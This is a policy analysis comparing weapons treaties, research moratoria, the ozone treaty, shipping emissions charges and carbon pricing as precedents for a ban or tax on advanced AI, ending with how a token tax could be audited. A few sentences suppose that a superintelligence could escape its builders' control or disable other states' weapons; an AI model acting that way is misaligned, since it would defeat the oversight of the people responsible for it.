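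The EU has had much less success with a tax on financial trading. In 2011 the Commission proposed to charge 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. It hoped to raise €57 billion a year. Britain and Sweden opposed the plan. Sweden had taxed share trading in the 1980s, and much of the business had moved to London.

Because EU members could not agree unanimously on a financial transaction tax, eleven governments decided in 2013 to pursue one under a procedure that lets a group of members adopt a common law among themselves. Estonia later left. The remaining ten, including France and Germany, argued for years over which derivatives to tax and whether to exempt pension funds, and never agreed. A group of willing states can therefore fail to adopt a tax even when no state outside the group has a veto. States that wanted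 a compute tax might have similar arguments about which computing to exempt.

France has had its own tax on purchases of shares in large French companies since 2012. The tax applies wherever the trade takes place, so traders can't avoid it by moving to London. Similarly, an AI company couldn't avoid a tax on AI use by moving its servers.

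## The record of weapons treaties and research moratoria

Governments have banned several kinds of weapon by treaty, including some that they already owned in large numbers. These bans are the nearest precedents for a ban on advanced AI, but they worked in different ways. The nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons, and the landmine treaty went ahead without the major powers. The biological treaty had no inspectors, while the chemical treaty allowed inspections of private factories.

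| Treaty | Signed, in force | Members | Main bargain | Main breach | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968, 1970 | 191 | Five states keep the weapons, the rest get civilian technology and accept inspections | North Korea built a bomb | Nearly universal, but under strain |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972, 1975 | almost 190 | Nobody may have the weapons | Large secret Soviet program | In force, without inspectors |
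| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993, 1997 | 193 | Members destroy the weapons and open chemical plants to inspectors | Syria used them after joining | All declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Landmine Convention | 1997, 1999 | just over 160 | Members give up the mines and clear mined land | Ukraine "suspended" the treaty | Five members have left |

### Nuclear weapons for five states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has different rules for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and for all other members. The first group (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promises not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire the weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

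According to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, more countries have ratified the NPT than any other arms agreement. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

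The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that it worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening states that didn't.

The NPT bargain is now under strain. In May 2026 members failed to agree on a final text at their five-yearly review conference for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. In November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a law on leaving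 the NPT if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

A failed review conference is weaker evidence that a treaty is declining than a member's withdrawal would be. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and thinks these conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. Members remain bound by their obligations whether or not they agree on a text.

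Like nuclear technology, AI has valuable civilian uses and a supply chain that a few states control. The NPT is therefore a fairly good precedent for a treaty under which the United States and China keep advanced AI and give other countries access to its benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this kind of agreement the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. But the agreement wouldn't be a ban on advanced AI, because the two leading countries could continue to build it.

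The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can survive a few failures. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, one failure would be too many. The NPT is also a warning, because the five nuclear powers it recognizes promised to negotiate disarmament, and all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after it took effect.

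### Biological weapons and the ban without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons that covered research and included inspections. President Nixon unilaterally ended the American program that November and supported the British proposal. But the treaty text the United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated left out both the research ban and the inspections, as Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony to the US Congress.

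At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them in the agriculture and health ministries or in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven were standby factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

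Western governments suspected cheating, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they learned the scale of the program only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

Exposing the program didn't end it. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it, while his military was lying to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to let foreign experts visit its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits failed in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of these laboratories were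 still closed to outsiders.

Leitenberg's account also raises doubts about the idea that states keep a ban when they have little use for the weapon. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and its bombers and munitions for delivering biological agents couldn't reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

The research limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be about as hard to check as the Biological Weapons Convention, since small teams can do AI research or bioweapons work in ordinary buildings. Large training runs would be easier to check because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The Soviet case also shows that a president could sign an AI treaty in good faith and then fail to control the country's military program.

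### Chemical weapons and inspectors in private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, medicines or plastics, so the negotiators couldn't ban them outright. They sorted chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Companies must report what they make above set quantities, and the OPCW, an international body in The Hague, inspects some of the plants. It carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

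Chemical companies helped design the inspection system for the Chemical Weapons Convention and tested it in trial inspections before the treaty took effect. They had reasons to cooperate. The inspection rules protect trade secrets, and the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies would have lost business if the United States had stayed out. The chip restrictions in the 2025 draft AI treaty would give countries a similar reason to join.

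By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,000 metric tons of chemical weapons they had declared, most of them Russian or American. This is the largest verified destruction of a whole class of weapons by major powers.

Despite that figure, compliance has been incomplete. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It handed over about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons, but kept some back and used sarin again, as well as chlorine. According to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Russia denied it, and the treaty provided no way to force it to change its account.

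The convention's most relevant feature for AI may be the challenge inspection, which no government had ever demanded by 2025. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. Under the draft AI treaty, by contrast, a single veto from the United States or China could block an inspection. The US Congress passed a law allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. If Washington wanted the same exception for data centers, it would create a very large loophole in a ban on advanced AI.

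The chemical weapons treaty was difficult because chemicals have both civilian and military uses. AI does too, and a ban on advanced AI would also need private companies to cooperate. But the treaty only required chemical companies to do some paperwork and give up a few minor products, while a ban would stop AI companies from making their most important future product.

### Landmines and the ban without major powers

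Canada led the campaign for the Landmine Convention, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Members must destroy their stocks of anti-personnel mines within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Supporters of the treaty preferred to go ahead without these countries rather than weaken the rules to include them.

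The treaty has still done a lot of good. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and for years even some governments outside the treaty mostly stopped using or exporting them. In 2025 deminers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometers, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a British demining charity.

But states have left when they thought they needed the weapon. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. A member can normally leave with six months' notice, but a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the member is fighting a war.

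The five countries that withdrew were only about 3% of the treaty's members, but they had some of the strongest reasons to want mines. Compliance had been easy for them while Russia seemed peaceful. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member, so the withdrawals don't explain it.

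A partial landmine ban reduces casualties because fewer mines are laid. A partial AI tax would likewise raise some money, but a partial ban on advanced AI would achieve very little if the leading developers kept building it.

### Limits between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their most dangerous weapons while each regarded the other as its main enemy. They started in 1958 with an informal pause in nuclear tests, along with Britain. The Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. Two years later, the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but continued to test underground.

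Formal limits on the weapons followed.

| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defenses against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 strategic warheads each | Expired, New START followed |
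| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Expired without a successor |

These agreements, together with cuts the two governments made on their own, helped reduce the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think START was possible because additional warheads had become nearly worthless. If a surprise attack destroyed 90% of a country's 1,550 deployed warheads, it would still have 155, enough to devastate the attacker. With twice as many, it would have 310 left, which would hardly change the attacker's decision. For the same reason, a rival that hid 50 extra warheads would gain little.

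Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If the most capable AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, or helps to build something even better, each side will keep wanting more, and even a little cheating could matter a great deal. A treaty would be easier if governments came to believe that further progress would add little to their security.

#### After New START

New START began to fail well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would still respect the treaty's limits. In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected the offer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new agreement that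 includes China. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

Six months later, there was still no dialogue, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

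Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons at an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. They announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no limits on weapons and no date for negotiations. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such limits, calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". It notes that the five recognized nuclear powers have had a similar dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on arms control.

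China's growing arsenal made a treaty between two countries less attractive to the United States. An AI treaty between the United States and China could have the same problem if a third country caught up. To prevent this, the draft by Scher and colleagues would control other countries' chips, which the nuclear treaties had no need to do.

The lapse of nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow suggests that a ban on advanced AI might not last, but it doesn't show that a ban would be useless. Those limits lasted in one form or another for most of five decades, and even ten years could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

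### Pauses in research

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous research without a treaty. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own rules in 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

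Professional norms explain this success better than law or weak demand, since there was no law and biologists badly wanted to do the experiments. But the moratorium was a delay of only about seven months for a small community that depended on public funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the scientists themselves were the most determined to end it. The norm also didn't bind governments with secret programs. The Soviet Union was expanding its weapons program in those years to exploit the new genetics.

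After the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born. The bans can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has no federal one. The procedure was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, but the main reason was probably that few people wanted it when other fertility treatments were available.

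Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. More than 70 countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. Many scientists had already said it was too early to do so when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in November 2018. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Norms and rules did not stop one determined researcher, although the punishment may have deterred others. Demand is also low because most couples can avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos. Several American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025, so the restraint may soon be harder to maintain.

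AI has the kind of small expert community that helped Berg's moratorium, but demand for AI is far stronger than demand for cloning. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company announced one. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that professional pressure is too weak to hold back a technology that could make a company extremely rich or shift the balance of power.

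Temporary pauses don't always end on schedule. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding three years later under a new review process. Germany's three-month suspension of its older nuclear reactors in 2011 turned into a permanent exit from nuclear power. A government that supports a short AI pause might reasonably worry that the pause will become permanent, especially if nobody has agreed on what evidence would be enough to end it.

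### Has a major power ever given up a powerful weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that there is no clear case of great powers agreeing not to develop an important weapon when nothing else could do the same job. If that were true, it would count heavily against a ban.

Major powers have agreed to ban some weapons for which they had substitutes. The states that led the negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention had nuclear weapons, which deterred enemies better than biological weapons and did not risk infecting the attacker's own side. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, provided the Soviet Union joined. American planners assumed that they would respond to a chemical attack with massive conventional bombing, according to Leitenberg (2019). The 1967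 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but missiles on the ground could already reach the same targets.

Three agreements are harder to explain away.

| Agreement | What rivals gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Most new battleships for ten years, and many existing ones | Their remaining battleships, plus cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers |
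| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | National defenses against long-range missiles | Small local defenses, and the ability to retaliate |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched medium-range missiles | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and long-range missiles |

In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop an expensive race to build battleships, then the most powerful naval weapons. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The 2025 draft AI treaty has a similar structure, since it would let people keep today's models but forbid larger ones. After the naval treaty, the navies began competing in cruisers instead, and Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

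The 1972 missile-defense treaty is probably the best counterexample, because nothing else could shoot down an incoming warhead. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that the defenses of that time didn't work well enough to change the strategic balance, and that the United States left the treaty once better defenses seemed possible. The reply is good but relies partly on hindsight. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building these defenses in 1972 and couldn't be sure how far they would improve. Both gave them up largely because each feared that a successful defense would provoke the other into building more missiles.

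The INF Treaty banned missiles that had obvious substitutes, so it doesn't refute the main claim, but it does weaken the related claim that great powers won't accept intrusive inspections. For 13 years American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could evidently manage the trade-off between inspection and secrecy when the inspectors were looking for large missiles.

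A weaker version of the claim still holds. Major powers have accepted limits on important weapons, but they have never completely given up a weapon that clearly worked and had no substitute. However, very few technologies meet that description, and it is easy to decide afterwards that any weapon states gave up was weak or replaceable.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and major powers have seriously discussed giving them up perhaps twice. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but disagreed over missile defense. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance of success, both would fail 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The record is therefore consistent with a ban being difficult but possible.

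Whether advanced AI has a substitute depends on what governments want it for. Existing models could still provide many of the economic benefits. Under past weapons treaties, military substitutes mainly protected countries in case others cheated. American nuclear weapons protected the United States even while the Soviet Union was secretly producing anthrax. They might also deter a country that was secretly training a forbidden model, but perhaps not one whose superintelligence could disable them.

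Advanced AI might also resemble biological weapons in endangering whoever builds it. If governments believed that a superintelligence would probably escape their control, they would lose much less by giving it up, and the lack of a substitute would matter less. The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason not to rely on this, since its leaders risked an accident to build weapons they hardly needed.

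## Phase-outs and levies in pollution treaties

Governments have tried both bans and charges to reduce pollution, and bans have sometimes been easier to agree on. Every country has joined the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, while governments have twice put off adopting a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions.

### How the ozone treaty works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to an OECD history, the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

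The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, at first limited CFC use rather than banning it. Rich countries had to freeze their use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992, as the science became more alarming and substitutes appeared. The table shows the current schedule, from the UN Environment Programme's *Annex A*.

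| | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | – | January 2005 |
| 75% cut | January 1994 | – |
| 85% cut | – | January 2007 |
| Phase-out, except essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The limits cover both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Each government decides how to stay within the limits.

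The Montreal Protocol's trade rules (UNEP, *Article 4*) required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to ban imports of products containing CFCs from non-members. A country outside the treaty therefore lost more of its market each time another country joined. Game theorists recommend clubs that penalize non-members in this way. The rules also kept CFC factories from moving to non-members. Brack, who studied the rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether encouraging countries to join or preventing factories from moving had been the more important aim.

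Under the Montreal Protocol, a non-member could avoid the trade restrictions if members found that it was following the same limits and reporting its data. Taiwan couldn't join the protocol but followed its cuts anyway. An AI treaty might need a similar rule for Taiwan, which would have trouble signing it.

The negotiators also considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible, because inspectors can't tell how a circuit board was cleaned. A ban on advanced AI would have the same difficulty with software or drugs that a banned model helped design.

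The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990, rich countries set up a fund to cover the extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both soon did. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. It has since received more than $4 billion.

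### Why producers accepted it

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell substitutes, which cost more and would have had few buyers while CFCs were legal. European producers resisted limits longer, partly because they suspected that DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes.

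The treaty also cost far less than the harm it prevented. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. In Barrett's example with ten states, by contrast, a state that acts alone spends 5 to get 2.

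### What the treaty achieved

The Montreal Protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). Its members have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by mid-century (Down To Earth, *Earth’s protective layer on track to return to 1980s levels by mid-century*, 2025).

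At its worst in 2025, the ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). One mild year could be due to the weather, so the long-term trend is better evidence.

Some of the cuts in CFC use would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, since several rich countries went faster than it required. But nearly every developing country had also given up CFCs by 2010, which probably would not have happened without the treaty's trade rules and fund.

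The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although members reported almost no production. Researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of cheating, but cheating for that long might defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

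### The American tax on CFCs

The United States used a tax to help meet its limits. From January 1990, companies that made or imported CFCs owed

tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion factor

In 1990 the base rate was $1.37 a pound, and the most common CFCs had a factor of 1. CFC-113, a solvent used to clean electronics, had a factor of 0.8, so the tax on it was about $1.10 a pound. Common CFCs had cost less than a dollar a pound, so the tax more than doubled their price if sellers passed it on in full. Congress raised the base rate to $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995.

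Congress introduced the tax partly because limits can make a product more profitable. If companies sell 100 million pounds of a chemical at $1 a pound, and each pound costs 80 cents to make, their profit is $20 million. If a limit then cuts sales to 80 million pounds and the price rises to $1.50, their profit rises to $56 million. A tax of 45 cents a pound would give the government $36 million of that and leave the companies with the original $20 million. Producers therefore have a reason to prefer a limit to a tax, at least until the limit reaches zero.

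American CFC production soon fell below the legal limit, which suggests that the tax was reducing it further. The treaty's deadline still mattered, because companies knew that CFCs would become illegal even if they were willing to pay the tax. Calero's proposal for AI similarly combines a cap on research compute with a tax below the cap.

The tax also covered imported products made with CFCs. The treaty's members had found these products too difficult to ban. An importer who couldn't find out how much of the chemicals a factory had used could pay 1% of the product's value instead. A country that wanted to tax the compute behind foreign AI services could similarly charge a default percentage of the service's price when the amount of compute was unknown.

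The American tax is good evidence that a national tax can support an international ban. Congress didn't have to persuade other governments to adopt the same rate, though, so the tax provides no evidence that states would agree on a common one.

### A charge on shipping emissions

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, set a goal of cutting shipping's emissions to net zero by around 2050. Pacific island nations wanted a flat levy on every ton of emissions, and more than 60 countries supported the idea by early 2025 (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members own or operate more than 80% of commercial ships, also supported it.

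Supporters of a flat levy disagreed widely about its rate. The shipping industry proposed $20 a ton, the EU $100 and the Pacific islands at least $150. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and others opposed any flat levy, arguing that it would hurt developing countries' exports and make food more expensive. Negotiators dropped the levy because they wanted broader agreement, although one analysis found that its supporters could probably have won a vote.

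Its replacement, the Net-Zero Framework, would limit how polluting a ship's fuel may be and charge owners for exceeding the limits. It would apply to large ships, those above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85% of the carbon dioxide from international shipping (IMO, 2025). In 2028 a ship would have to cut its emissions per unit of energy by 4% to meet an easier target and by 17% to meet a harder one. By 2035 the targets would rise to 30% and 43%. Owners would pay $380 for each ton of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each ton between the two.

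Suppose a ship burns ordinary fuel and emits 10,000 tons in 2028. The charge is $152,000 for the 400 tons above the easier target and $130,000 for the 1,300 tons between the two targets. The total is $282,000, or about $28 per ton emitted.

| Charge | Cost to the ship for 10,000 tons |
|---|---|
| Flat levy of $20 (shipping industry) | $200,000 |
| Net-Zero Framework in 2028 | $282,000 |
| Flat levy of $100 (EU) | $1 million |
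| Net-Zero Framework in 2035, if unit prices stay the same | $1.27 million |
| Flat levy of $150 (Pacific islands) | $1.5 million |

The compromise would therefore have started close to what the industry had suggested. Researchers at University College London expected it to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, for a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries. They also expected it to cut emissions to only 10% below the 2008 level by 2030, half the IMO's minimum goal.

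#### From approval to postponement

In April 2025 governments approved the draft agreement on shipping emissions by 63 votes to 16. Pacific islands that found it too weak were among the 25 countries that abstained. The United States had walked out halfway through the talks. Formal adoption was due in October and needed a two-thirds majority. Countries that voted against the agreement would still be bound by it as members, according to BBC's *Global breakthrough to tackle shipping emissions*.

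In an August statement published by its Department of Energy, the US government said it would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other countries went ahead with the framework. It later threatened tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions. At the October meeting, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the proposal passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). If the 49 had voted for adoption and the 57 against, the framework would have had 46% of the votes, short of the required two thirds.

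Several delegates told Argus that the delay was due more to "outside pressures" than to the text. That seems right, because governments changed sides within six months while the proposal barely changed.

In spring 2026 most governments again accepted the framework as the basis for further talks, according to Ammonia Energy Association's *MEPC84* (2026). They met in London from November 30 to December 4 but didn't vote on it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had again threatened sanctions on supporters' ships and cargo. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could make later work on the rules harder, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

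Governments left the talks with a three-page outline for a new text. The outline would replace the two targets with one, to be split in two later, but doesn't say how strict the targets would be. It would also let owners who missed the target invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could then earn a return for missing their targets. If the ship in the example owed $282,000, its owner might put the money into a profitable fuel plant and keep the shares.

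Talks resume in April 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. Tuvalu is considering taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

### A global carbon price and the EU's border charge

Attempts to set a common price for all carbon dioxide have gone no better. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon, starting at the equivalent of $3 per barrel of oil, on condition that other rich countries did something similar. They didn't, and EU governments couldn't agree on the tax. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement sets a common price. In 2021 IMF staff proposed a minimum price for a few large emitters, at $75 a ton for rich countries, $50 for middle-income ones and $25 for poor ones. No group of governments has adopted it.

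Many governments have priced carbon on their own. By 2025, about 80 national and regional carbon prices covered roughly 28% of the world's emissions, at rates from less than a dollar to well over $100 a ton. Countries with high prices worry about leakage, in which production in industries such as steel moves to countries with lower prices.

The EU puts a carbon charge on imported cement, steel, aluminum, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. It applies to goods imported since January 2026, but importers pay only a small part of the full charge at first, and the share rises to 100% by 2034. If making a ton of steel releases two tons of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, the full charge is €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €30 per ton of carbon dioxide at home, the importer owes €100.

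The exporting country can therefore collect part of the money by introducing its own carbon price, much as low-tax countries can under the global minimum tax on profits. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization. The EU can protect its carbon price without a worldwide agreement only because exporters don't want to lose access to its market.

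### What explains the difference

The shipping charge met resistance partly because some governments oppose mandatory pricing itself. Mandatory pricing is one of the main disputes in the shipping talks, and the United States has proposed voluntary rewards instead. The charge would also have sent money to an international fund, which is harder for governments to defend at home than a tax whose revenue they keep. Most designs for a common AI tax would avoid that problem.

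But the shipping framework also limits polluting fuel, and oil-producing countries resisted that limit too. Saudi Arabia's group wanted the first target to be only 1.9%. A treaty that banned oil-burning ships would presumably have met even more resistance than a charge of $28 a ton. For the same pollutant, a modest price may well be easier to agree on than a ban.

Cost and the availability of substitutes probably matter more. The companies that gave up CFCs could sell the replacements, while a country that exports oil can't easily switch to selling green ammonia. Cleaner fuels are still scarce. Biofuels made up only 1.2% of reported marine fuel in 2025. Shipowners accepted a levy because most of them could pass it on to customers, but their support didn't reduce the oil producers' losses.

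A ban is easier to check when there are few producers, but each producer then has more influence. DuPont's influence made its support valuable, and would have made its opposition a serious obstacle. The leading AI companies are in a similar position.

The outcomes may also have differed because the United States pushed for the ozone treaty but threatened countries that supported the shipping charge. If it had supported the charge and opposed the ozone treaty, the outcomes might have been reversed.

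The Kigali Amendment of 2016 helps to rule out the explanation that governments care less about the climate than about skin cancer. It extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to cut HFCs by at least 80% over several decades, and 164 have ratified the amendment, according to the WMO. However, HFCs also have substitutes that the same companies can sell, so this case doesn't show how much of the effect came from the limit and how much from the substitutes.

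The ozone and shipping cases show that a price is not always easier to agree on than a ban, but they are much weaker evidence that states would ban advanced AI. Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers, and most of them are American, but AI is their main business and they have no replacement for more capable models. The United States would have gained by giving up CFCs even if no other country had, whereas if it alone halted advanced AI, it would remain exposed to superintelligence built elsewhere.

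## Whether compliance could be checked

A ban on advanced AI would be harder to check than a tax on AI sales, mainly because inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips. Tax officials could start with invoices and tolerate some mistakes. But a tax meant to stop dangerous projects would need nearly the same monitoring as a ban.

### Auditing a token tax

Irwin and colleagues would leave much of the checking to cloud companies, which rent computing power to AI developers. These companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. They would also have to record tokens, so tax officials could compare those records with what the developer declared.

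The audit would have three stages. The cloud company would first try to confirm the number of tokens without seeing inside the model. If it couldn't, the developer would pay a standard charge based on how many tokens that kind of model normally uses. If that failed too, an auditor would inspect the system that generated the tokens.

Irwin and colleagues describe the outside check and the standard charge as unsolved problems, so only the inspection would work today. They would still prefer to keep inspections as a last resort. A law requiring inspections would be hard to pass because developers would have to reveal valuable secrets.

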